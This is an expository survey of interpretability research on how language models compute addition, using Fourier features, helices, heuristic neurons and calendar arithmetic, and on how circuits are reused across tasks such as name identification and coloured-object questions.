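To add 36 and 59, a model can add their angles on each circle. On the circle of period 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These add to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180, the position of 5, so the last digit of the sum is 5. On the circle of period 100, the angles add to 0.95 of a turn, so the sum is about 95.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They ran a model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the stream's activation at that number's position with a reconstruction of the activation for the correct number, and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose. The table compares the actual activation in GPT-J with three reconstructions, each built from nine quantities. Principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most.

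| Source of the patch | Adding two numbers | Subtracting 23 | Multiplying by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 8.34 | 7.45 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 5.16 |
| Principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix reproduced 86% of the effect of the actual activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect, so the result isn't simply due to the formula's flexibility. For multiplication, the helix did worse than the principal components, so the models must store something about numbers that the helix misses.

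In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the final position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. 20 of the model's 448 heads accounted for 84% of the heads' total effect.

The account is less complete for individual neurons. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to complete 80% of the prompts. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with formulas based on the helix, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. They could not isolate the central step, in which the MLP blocks turn two helices into one, but they suspect that the blocks use the same trigonometric identities as the modular addition network. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that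 a model may use the clock together with other methods.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's MLP blocks from a large set of sparse features, then mapped which features influenced which others on this prompt. The reproduction had an error of about 22%, so the map could miss parts of the computation.

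The map for 36 + 59 has one path for the sum's approximate size, another for its last digit, and a third of intermediate precision. On the first path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the second, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a lookup feature for that combination, which then activates "the sum ends in 5". Together, the approximate and last-digit paths give 95. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

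The researchers then suppressed individual features. Suppressing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as one would expect if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The paths are clearly separate to some extent, but this simple rule doesn't predict every answer.

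A model might need lookup features because a neuron that adds a contribution from each number, and is active when the total is above zero, cannot separate sums equal to 5 from other sums. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but inactive for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. Both pairs of sums contain the same four numbers in the same positions, so the neuron's two totals add up to the same amount for each pair. If both totals are positive for the first pair, at least one must be positive for the second. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, such as recognising particular combinations of last digits.

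The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped predict that a period starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45, because earlier periods had lasted about 39 minutes. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year 1995. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

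Dating journal volumes and adding numbers require the same operation, so treating them as different tasks complicates the test of specificity. Removing the lookup feature would damage both, which the test would count as evidence against a circuit specific to addition. The feature can also contribute to an intermediate result. In a line of code containing (4 + 5) * 3, similar features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards outputting "9" but also contributed to the multiplication that led to 27.

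### Training on addition alone

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found a similar division between size and last digit and asked where it came from. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on sums of two numbers up to 260. The model reached 99.7% accuracy on sums it had not seen.

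They analysed its answer scores as a mixture of waves along the number line. Low-frequency (long-period) waves are high for all numbers of roughly the right size, while high-frequency (short-period) waves are high for all numbers with the right remainder when divided by 2, 5 or 10. They then filtered out one kind of wave at a time from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLP blocks or both. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

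| Filtered outputs | Low frequencies removed | High frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP blocks only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The MLP blocks mainly supplied the approximate size, and attention contributed more to finding the remainder. The errors fit this description. With low frequencies removed from the MLP blocks, answers were often off by 10, 50 or 100 but ended in the right digit. With high frequencies removed from attention, they were off by less than 6. Kantamneni and Tegmark, however, found that GPT-J combines the numbers mostly in its MLP blocks. Two models can apparently use similar waves but compute them in different components.

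Zhou and colleagues then trained the same architecture on the same sums from random starting weights. It reached only 94.4% accuracy. It had learned the low frequencies but showed no sign of the high ones, so it often missed the answer by one. GPT-2 small trained from scratch reached only 54%. But when the researchers gave it the pretrained model's number embeddings, froze them, and trained the other weights from random values, it reached 100% with each of five random seeds.

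The network trained only on addition learned the cruder method, and it lacked a representation that came from training on general text. This runs against a simple view of circuits, in which training on one task gives a clean mechanism and broad training makes it messier. The modular addition network learned circles because its answers wrap around, which circles obviously suit. Ordinary addition puts less pressure on a network to represent numbers that way, since a rough estimate of size already gets it close to the answer.

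In the successful version of GPT-2 small, only the embeddings came from broad training. The model learned everything else from addition alone and had no other task to perform. The experiment therefore shows that general text can supply useful inputs to an addition circuit, but not that a broadly trained model keeps such a circuit separate from its other parts.

Networks trained only on addition can also learn a well-organised method. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) examined a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers with a fixed number of digits. The transformer processed the digits in parallel streams and used different algorithms for different positions, a mechanism not much like a clock.

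### Why the tokens matter

Later work by part of the same team suggests that the way a model splits numbers into tokens explains much of the variation. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with 300 million weights only on addition. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, and the model read and wrote them in groups of up to three digits. To compute 2,700 + 1,600, for example, it must add 700 and 600, write "300" in the last group and carry 1 to the next. Each group in the answer is therefore a sum modulo 1,000, so the task contains modular addition even though the full sum never wraps around.

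With both training algorithms the researchers tried, the networks in this version learned clear periodic features, and a simple classifier could read a number's remainder on division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly. In the other version, every number and sum was a single token below 1,000, so no sum wrapped around. The features then varied with the training algorithm and the random seed. One algorithm produced waves with periods unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. With the other algorithm, the network generalised with one seed but never did with the second.

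The networks that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch also had single-token numbers, so they belong to the unstable version. The networks' failure to learn high frequencies is probably not a general consequence of training on addition alone. The later study used only two seeds for each algorithm, but the contrast between the two versions is large.

Fu and colleagues also warn that periodic patterns are easy to find and can be useless. They trained several kinds of network on the same ten billion tokens of ordinary text. The number embeddings of an LSTM had a stronger wave of period 10 than those of a transformer, yet a classifier could not use them to tell which numbers had the same last digit. This is possible because the average embedding of numbers ending in 5 may differ from that of numbers ending in 6 even when the individual embeddings are so scattered that the two groups overlap.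 Such waves appear even in a count of how often each number occurs in the text.

The transformer's embeddings separated the last digits well, scoring 85 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. When the researchers swapped numbers between passages, so that they no longer matched the words around them, the score fell to 29, but the waves remained just as visible. The useful part of the representation therefore depends on how people use numbers in text, and a spike in a frequency chart is weak evidence that a model has it. The filtering and embedding experiments by Zhou and colleagues are much better evidence because they changed the models' answers.

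### Heuristic neurons as parts of a wave

The heuristics and the clock may be two descriptions of one computation. Suppose a neuron receives a wave of period 10 that peaks at 1 when the sum ends in 5, and is active only when the wave is above 0.9. At 94 and 96 the wave has already dropped to 0.81, so the neuron is active only for sums ending in 5. With a wave of period 100 that peaks at 95 and a threshold of 0.8, the neuron is active for sums from 85 to 105. (It would also be active for sums 100 higher or lower, unless the steadily rising part of the helix prevented this.)

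Nikankin and colleagues would describe the first neuron as following a remainder rule and the second as following a range rule, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe both as reading from circles. A wave of period 2 is even simpler, since it is high for odd sums and low for even ones, or the reverse.

The waves can also replace the four invented neurons in the earlier table. If the waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 have equal weight and all peak at 95, the candidates score as follows.

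| Candidate | 85 | 93 | 94 | 95 | 97 | 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of four waves | 3.81 | 1.49 | 1.12 | 4.00 | 1.49 | 3.81 |

The answer is the same, but the closest competing answers are now exactly ten away. Real models tend to miss by multiples of 10. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-J and another language model, Phi-2, a few worked examples and then a sum, 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's were of this kind. This fits the wave account, but a model that used separate rules would make the same mistakes if its rules for the last digit were reliable and its rules for the range were weak.

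Testing whether the neurons are coordinated would distinguish the accounts. In a true bag of heuristics, each neuron promotes its own set of answers independently. In a Fourier computation, neurons with the same period should write to the same circle, in different directions that sum to point to the right answer.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found this kind of coordination in Llama-3.1-8B. They located a subspace that carries the answer just after the MLP block in layer 18, then looked for neurons in that block whose output lies largely within that subspace. Only 28 neurons qualified, about 0.2% of the block. Removing them lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the block lowered it only to 86%. Most of the new errors in the second case came from sums of two large numbers, so the selection probably missed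 some neurons with long periods.

The 28 neurons divide into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group is active at regular intervals along the number line and writes to the circle with the same period. Within a group, the neurons write in different directions. For 18 + 4, which the researchers posed as a question about the time of day, the combined output of the period-10 group points to 2, the last digit of 22. The period-5 and period-20 groups also give 2, and the period-2 group indicates that the answer is even. He and colleagues described a similar arrangement in a small modular addition network, where neurons with different phases are individually noisy but accurate together.

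The two neurons of period 2 fit both descriptions, as heuristics and as parts of a wave, especially well. One is active when one number is even and the other is odd. The second is active when both numbers are even but not when both are odd, although the sum is even in either case. Each looks like an incomplete heuristic, like those Nikankin and colleagues found that miss some of the sums their rules should cover. Yet the neurons' outputs point in opposite directions along the same line, as a wave of period 2 requires. When Feucht and colleagues removed both neurons during questions about months, probability shifted from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

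### What remains in dispute

This is good evidence that many heuristic neurons are parts of a Fourier computation. But it comes from one layer of one model, and Feucht and colleagues caution against assuming that other models work the same way. The bag of heuristics covers 16 layers. Many of its neurons may belong to the later stage that turns a computed sum into an answer token, where a neuron could promote a range of answers without belonging to a coordinated group.

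Some patterns are also difficult to describe as waves. The Anthropic researchers found features for sums that begin with particular digits, such as 9, but numbers like 9, 95 and 950 do not occur at regular intervals. A rule that applies when the two numbers are equal is also hard to express as a wave in their sum. Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that Fourier features were real but gave only a partial view, because many heuristics rely on them and others use different features. The losses in the helix experiments partly support this, although imperfect fits may account for some of the loss.

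How the model multiplies the waves for the two numbers is not fully understood. Llama's MLP blocks make this easier than GPT-J's, because each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them after passing one through a smooth threshold. A neuron could read one number through each sum and multiply the two directly, and the restriction that makes lookup features necessary would then not apply to it. Feucht and colleagues found that when the model reuses the 28 neurons for calendar questions, about 17 of them do read their inputs separately in this way. In plain addition, all 28 read both numbers through both sums, so direct multiplication of the two numbers doesn't describe them.

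The two accounts imply different circuits. The neurons that matter depend on the sum, as the prompt-by-prompt ablations showed, so a circuit made of heuristic neurons would score poorly on consistency between sums that fit different rules. The circles are the same for every sum, so a circuit defined by those directions is more consistent. But it is hardly specific to addition, since the helix had almost as much effect as the actual activation when GPT-J subtracted 23.

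## One addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours

Finding the month six months after August is addition modulo 12. A small network trained only on this task would probably learn to do it by rotation, with the months at 12 points around a circle. August, the eighth month, would be at 240 degrees. Adding six months would rotate it another 180 degrees to 420, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of February. By the same reasoning, a language model might have separate circuits for months, weekdays and hours, with periods of 12, 7 and 24.

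*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found that in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, activations at the name of a month lie on a circle in calendar order, and weekdays have a circle too. The researchers moved an activation to another month's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the whole activation. The models clearly use the circle, but it might only store the input month, with the addition happening elsewhere in another form.

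Feucht and colleagues found that, to work out which month is six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14 as it would in ordinary addition, and then converts 14 to February.

### Errors after December

The first hint comes from the model's mistakes. Feucht and colleagues asked questions such as "What month is six months after August?", with offsets of up to two full cycles, and split the results by whether counting forward to the answer passes the end of the cycle.

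| Task | Prompts | Accuracy overall | No wrapping needed | Wrapping needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 288 | 65.3% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 98 | 71.4% | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 1,152 | 70.8% | 100% | 60.6% |

Llama has much more difficulty working out four months after November than four months after January. If it added months on a circle of 12, the first would be no harder than the second, so December seems to be an end point for the model.

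This evidence is weak by itself, because the errors depend on how the question is asked. Llama-3.1-8B got 82% right with offsets of up to 12 months. Engels and colleagues tested the closely related Llama 3 8B on the same range, using a prompt that began "Let's do some calendar math" and taking the highest-scoring month as the answer. That model got 143 of 144 right, so it missed at most one of the cases that wrap past December.

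### Finding the subspace that carries a variable

Feucht and colleagues first patched whole activations to see what the model computes. The offset reaches the final token position at about layer 15, the month follows over the next few layers, and the answer is present after layer 18. Because the offset is already in the vector when the month arrives, patching the whole vector cannot separate the two.

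They therefore used distributed alignment search, a method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher proposes an algorithm with named variables, here the starting month, the offset and the answer, and then searches for a subspace that carries each one. If **h** is the activation on the original prompt and **s** is the activation on another prompt, the method replaces **h** with

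**h** + *R*ᵀ(*R***s** − *R***h**)

The rows of the matrix *R* are *k* perpendicular directions of length 1. The formula copies the other prompt's values along those directions and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. With the model's weights frozen, training adjusts *R* until the swap changes the answer as the algorithm predicts.

Suppose the original prompt asks for one month after July and the other for three months after January. Swapping in the other prompt's starting month should give one month after January, which is February. Swapping in its offset should give three months after July, which is October. Swapping in its answer should give April. The method's score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means that all possible swaps have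 the same effect in the network as in the proposed algorithm.

Feucht and colleagues used 4,096 pairs of correctly answered prompts for each task and kept 512 of them for testing. Their best scores at layer 18 were as follows.

| Task | Starting item, before the MLP block | Offset, before the MLP block | Answer, after the MLP block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
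| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

For months and weekdays, each variable needed only 8 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. In the three calendar and clock tasks, the two inputs are separate just before the layer-18 MLP block, and the answer is available just after it. That block must therefore do much of the combining. In ordinary addition the two numbers are harder to separate, perhaps because earlier parts of the model have already begun to mix them.

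These scores don't yet rule out a circle of 12. The answer subspace for months might hold the sum 14, a position on the month circle or "February", and all three would pass the test. Geiger and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in one of their experiments, where a subspace that seemed to represent a logical relation between words could be broken down into parts that represented the words themselves.

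### Moving a sum from one task to another

Patching between tasks can distinguish these possibilities. Feucht and colleagues took the activation from a month prompt such as "six months after August" and patched it into an ordinary addition prompt, within the two tasks' combined answer subspaces. At layer 18, the model gave the unwrapped sum, 14 in this example, more than 60% of the time. It could not have recovered 14 if the subspace held only a position on a circle of 12, where 2 and 14 are the same point.

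Sometimes the model gave that sum plus 100. This is a natural mistake for a model that uses the base-10 periods. Because 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 all divide 100, the numbers 14 and 114 have the same position on the circle for each period.

The researchers also patched activations from month prompts that Llama had answered wrongly. In 63% of these interventions, the activation still held the correct sum, so the model had usually added correctly and made its mistake afterwards.

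Patching in the other direction also works. When the sum from "6 + 8 =" is patched into a month prompt at layer 18, the model tends to answer February. Patching succeeds less often as the sum grows, in a pattern that closely matches the model's normal errors on month questions. Large sums therefore cause the same difficulty whether they come from a calendar question or from plain arithmetic, which again indicates that the errors arise after the addition.

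This is the best evidence that the tasks share an operation. If their computations were merely packed into the same neurons, we would not expect them to be able to use each other's results.

Weekdays fit the shared addition mechanism less well. When Feucht and colleagues patched weekdays into addition, the sums came out 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. Steering weekday answers worked best when they counted Saturday as 0. The two numberings are compatible if we ignore the tens digit, because Saturday is 10 when Monday is 5. The researchers call this messy and don't claim to know how the model numbers the days.

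### Why the model needs more than the last digit

Base 10 is an unsurprising choice, since Levy and Geva (2024) had already found in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that language models represent numbers digit by digit. But it suits months badly. On the circle of period 10, 8 is at 288 degrees and 6 is at 216, which add up to one full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 4. The circle of period 5 also gives 4, and on the circle of period 2 the sum is even. All three results are as correct for 4 and 24 as they are for 14.

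| Sum | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Period 50 | Period 12 | Month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | February |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | April |
| 14 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 14 | 2 | February |
| 24 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 | 0 | December |

With only the short periods, the model couldn't distinguish April, February and December (sums of 4, 14 and 24). The circle of period 20 puts 4 and 14 on opposite sides, but it puts 24 at the same point as 4. The circle of period 50 separates all three by at least 72 degrees.

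A mechanism with period 12 would give 2 and 14 the same position. Month questions require this, but ordinary addition has to distinguish the two numbers. The base-10 mechanism keeps them separate, so it can be used for both tasks if a further step converts 14 to 2 for month questions.

### Steering with probes trained on addition

Feucht and colleagues trained Fourier probes, which are linear readouts of the sine and cosine of a sum at a given period. They trained the probes only on plain addition prompts, but the probes also detected sums in questions about months, weekdays and hours. They then used the probes to change the model's answers. To steer an answer towards June, they set the angle at each period to the angle for 6, whatever the question was.

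On average the target month received high probability, but only after the researchers scaled the circles by a factor of 10. Results also varied by prompt. Steering mostly worked on "seven months after January" and largely failed on "three months after January". Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, acknowledges in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that the need to enlarge the circles leaves the explanation incomplete. Activations this far from normal can have effects that the model's own activations never have. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this problem more generally.

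An informal replication suggests that the factor of 10 was higher than necessary. Yudin (2026), an independent researcher, reports in *Algorithms in a real LLM* that a factor of 5 steered the model to the target month 79% of the time, compared with 66% for a factor of 10. Yudin's results also suggest that the probes may not capture the whole mechanism. Deleting all 12 probe directions at layer 18 lowered accuracy on months only from 66% to 62%, and on addition from 92% to 86%. New probes could still find the sum until about 36 directions were deleted.

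Yudin takes this to mean that the model keeps several copies of the sum. That may be right, but in another of his tests, deleting 12 directions at layer 18 alone cut weekday accuracy from 69% to about 25%, and he doesn't explain why the two results differ so much. When he deleted such directions in eight layers at once, weekday accuracy fell to 29%, still above the 14% expected from guessing. The single-layer deletions didn't affect performance on questions about capital cities, which he used as a control.

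### The same neurons in four tasks

Removing neurons shows more clearly whether they are necessary. Feucht and colleagues applied the criterion they had used to identify the 28 addition neurons in the layer-18 MLP block, and found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these were among the 28 except one hours neuron. The Jaccard overlap with the addition neurons is therefore 0.57 (16/28) for months, 0.54 for weekdays and 0.86 for hours.

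The neurons not used for months and weekdays have long periods. Sums in those tasks reach at most 36 and 21, so a circle of period 100 is of little use. An overlap of 0.57 may therefore reflect one mechanism working on a smaller range of numbers, rather than two partly different mechanisms.

The table shows accuracy for offsets of up to one cycle. "Only the 28" means the researchers set every other neuron in that block to zero.

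| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 | Only the 28 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The neurons also behave similarly across tasks. One neuron with period 10 responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00 and seven months after June, which both add up to 13. It also responds to seventeen hours after 16:00, because that sum, 33, has the same last digit.

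Keeping only the 28 neurons preserves most of what this block contributes, and removing them lowers accuracy on all the tasks. Accuracy without them stays well above guessing, so they don't account for everything.

### What more practice on months changes

Further training on month questions could lead a model to develop a circle of period 12. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on month questions with sums up to 24, then tested it on sums up to 96. Accuracy rose from 36.3% to 71.9%. The base-10 circles' fit to the ideal shape (*R*²) improved by 0.23 on average, compared with about 0.04 for other periods. The probes came from plain addition, so they might have missed a new month circle in some unrelated direction. Still, fine-tuning on months seems to have strengthened the general mechanism instead of replacing it.

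Todd and colleagues then trained another copy without scoring its answers. They rewarded it only for placing the starting month and the offset at the right points on the base-10 circles, and its accuracy reached 73.3%. Blurry circles seem to have caused few of the original model's errors, because patching the sharpened circles into that model raised its accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. The researchers recovered most of the improvement by patching the 16 directions that had changed most, so the training must have altered something besides the circles.

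Feucht and colleagues did not work out how Llama converts 14 to February, although many of the errors seem to arise there. The model could look up each sum separately, subtract 12, or use a circle of period 12 at this late stage. It does poorly when asked directly for a sum modulo 12, so it probably can't rely on a general routine for remainders. The study also covers only one model and only questions that count forwards, and nobody has shown that "four months before July" uses the same neurons.

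### Numerals and number words

If different tasks send their inputs to one adder, a model with a working adder could still fail at an addition question because the inputs don't reach it. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, using 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. The models answered the same additions and subtractions in numerals ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

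For each format, the researchers compared every problem with a version in which plus and minus were swapped. They used gradients to estimate which MLP neurons made the model more likely to give one answer than the other, and took the top 1% as the circuit. They used the model's own answers, right or wrong, so the method finds the neurons the model relied on.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average Jaccard overlap with the numeral circuit |
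|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.005, so even the Italian figure is well above chance. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their numeral circuit were better at English problems (a correlation of 0.75). The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, but the Italian result was not statistically significant.

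The pattern also held for individual problems. When a problem in words barely engaged the numeral circuit, the model almost always got it wrong. Strong engagement made a right answer more likely but didn't guarantee it. To test whether this link was causal, de Varda and colleagues patched the numeral circuit's neurons. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the patch had more effect on problems the model answered correctly. The link was much weaker when they patched random neurons.

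The overlap figures are hard to interpret as a measure of how much machinery the formats share. The models got most of the word problems wrong, so a low overlap may partly mean that they weren't really adding. The researchers also point out that shared neurons don't prove a shared algorithm. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* shows somewhat more clearly where the sharing occurs. Across symbols, code and word problems, overlap peaks for a fairly small set of top-ranked neurons and falls as lower-ranked ones are added. This suggests that the formats share a core set of neurons, while other neurons are more specific to each format.

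### An operation with several routes through it

Llama has no circuit in layer 18 that is specific to months, because removing the neurons that month questions depend on would also damage weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. These neurons perform addition, and other tasks can use their output, so it is more natural to describe them by that operation than by task. To find the month six months after August, the model has to convert August to 8 before the addition and 14 to February after it.

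Errors can occur before or after the addition. Many of Llama's wrong answers about months come after a correct sum, whereas Italian number words may often fail to activate the adder at all. Describing the whole process as a single "month arithmetic" circuit, or reporting only one accuracy score, would hide this difference.

Addition may not be the only operation that a model reuses across tasks. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes a mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that compares the current position with a goal length and estimates how much remains. The model uses it to write a sentence with a fixed number of words and in various other tasks, including some where it has to infer the goal length from context. Adding and counting down are easy to define in advance, which makes them easier to recognise in different tasks.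 Researchers have no such definitions for most of what a language model does.

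## Case studies of parts reused between tasks

Researchers have a formula for addition that they can look for inside a model, but they have none for most language tasks. They can still trace a circuit for each of two tasks and compare which parts the circuits use and what those parts do. The best-known comparisons start from the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for the Mary-and-John sentences. They call the task indirect object identification because the missing name is the indirect object of "gave".

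### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", duplicate token heads detect the repeated name. At the second "John", they attend to the first one and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads also detect the repetition, but less directly. They normally help a model continue repeated text. If "A B" appeared earlier, an induction head at a new "A" attends to the old "B" and makes "B" more likely to come next. In this circuit, later heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John".

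S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) carry this information from the second "John" to the end of the sentence, where the name movers copy a name. This signal makes the name movers attend mostly to "Mary".

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching. Patching a head in the ordinary way can affect everything after it, but path patching changes only what one chosen later part receives from that head. This let them tell that the S-inhibition heads act by changing where the name movers attend.

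The signal mainly carries information about position. When the researchers patched the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs that indicated a different position, the effect was at least 88% as large as patching the S-inhibition heads. When the outputs indicated a different repeated name in the same position, the effect was less than 8% as large.

These steps aren't specific to indirect objects. Many tasks require a model to pick out one of several items in a text and copy it. The circuit is an incomplete account of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. It keeps 87% of the margin between the two names when it acts alone, but removing some sets of heads had effects on the circuit and the full model that differed by up to 87% of the normal margin.

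### From names to colours

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the same operations in Colored Objects, a task with quite different wording. A prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, then end with a question about the pencil's colour. GPT-2 small does badly at this task, so they used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. They first confirmed that it has a similar circuit for names.

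| Step | Names | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | The giver's name appears twice | The object in the question appears twice |
| Guide the mover heads | Inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name | Content gatherer heads steer them towards the right colour |
| Copy an item | Mover heads copy the other name | Mover heads copy a colour |

To check the middle step for colours, the researchers blocked the content gatherers from attending to the question. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as picking one of the three colours at random. Doing the same to three random heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

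The researchers took the most important 2% of heads at each stage of the analysis. The two circuits share 25 of 32 heads, a Jaccard overlap of 0.78. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.04. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to, belong only to the name circuit, and three content gatherer heads belong only to the colour circuit.

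### Repairing one task with the other's circuit

GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours on the table, but often the wrong one. The errors seem to arise because two parts of the name circuit behave differently on the colour task. For names, the inhibition heads keep the mover heads from attending to the wrong answer. For colours, the inhibition heads spread their attention over right and wrong answers alike, and the negative mover attends mostly to the first token of the prompt, which suggests it is inactive.

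Merullo and colleagues forced these four heads to split their attention between the two wrong colours.

| Heads adjusted | Accuracy on colours |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The change introduced no new mistakes. But the higher accuracy is not surprising by itself, because the researchers had to know the right answer to pick out the wrong colours. A head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to will help if someone directs its attention to the wrong answers.

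The effect on the mover heads is more informative. If the inhibition heads work as they do in the name circuit, the movers should attend less to the wrong colours. The movers' attention to those colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7 points, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

The intervention is stronger evidence of reuse than the 78% overlap, which shows only that the same heads matter for both tasks. A head could still receive different information in each task, or perform two unrelated computations. The intervention tests a connection between heads. The name circuit correctly predicted which later heads would respond and in which direction, for a task that had played no part in working out that circuit.

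However, the unmodified model does not benefit from this connection when it answers colour questions. The repair shows that the connection works on both kinds of text if the inhibition heads attend to the right places, which they normally don't do for colours. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so Merullo and colleagues suspect that the information about which object the question concerns arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use.

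### Two tasks with little in common

An overlap of 78% would mean little if any two circuits shared most of their heads, so Merullo and colleagues compared their result with the greater-than task, for which Hanna and colleagues had described a circuit in GPT-2 small in 2023. In this task, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32, and MLP blocks do most of the comparing. The greater-than circuit shares essentially no heads with the name circuit in GPT-2 small.

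In GPT-2 Medium, the greater-than circuit has 18 components. It shares three with the name circuit and four with the colour circuit. A circuit for naming capital cities has 16 components, including four mover heads that are also in both the name and colour circuits. Merullo and colleagues report these overlaps as 17% to 25%, but they divide the number of shared components by the size of the new circuit alone. Calculated the same way as the 78% figure, the overlaps would be roughly 7% to 10%.

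The few shared parts also have plausible roles. The three heads shared by the greater-than and names tasks are induction heads, which respond to the repeated "17", and the mover heads in the capitals circuit take the city's name from the country's position. These roles make the similarity between names and colours look meaningful, although Li and Subramani later found that circuits for quite different tasks can share many components.

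### Continuing a sequence

In *Interpreting Shared Circuits for Ordered Sequence Prediction in a Large Language Model*, Lan and Barez (2023) compared three tasks that are much more alike. GPT-2 small had to continue sequences of numerals, number words or months, placed in short phrases about people's births or lost objects. Lan and Barez removed components one at a time, as long as the remaining circuit kept at least 80% of the margin by which the full model scored the correct next item above the last one given. They then ran each circuit on all three tasks, with the name circuit as a control. The table shows how much of the full model's margin remained.

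| Circuit kept | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Names | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The numerals circuit is almost entirely contained in the number-words circuit, which may have extra parts for handling words. Both circuits do better on months than the months circuit does, because the search stops at about 80% and isn't designed to find the best circuit. The months circuit does much worse on the other two tasks.

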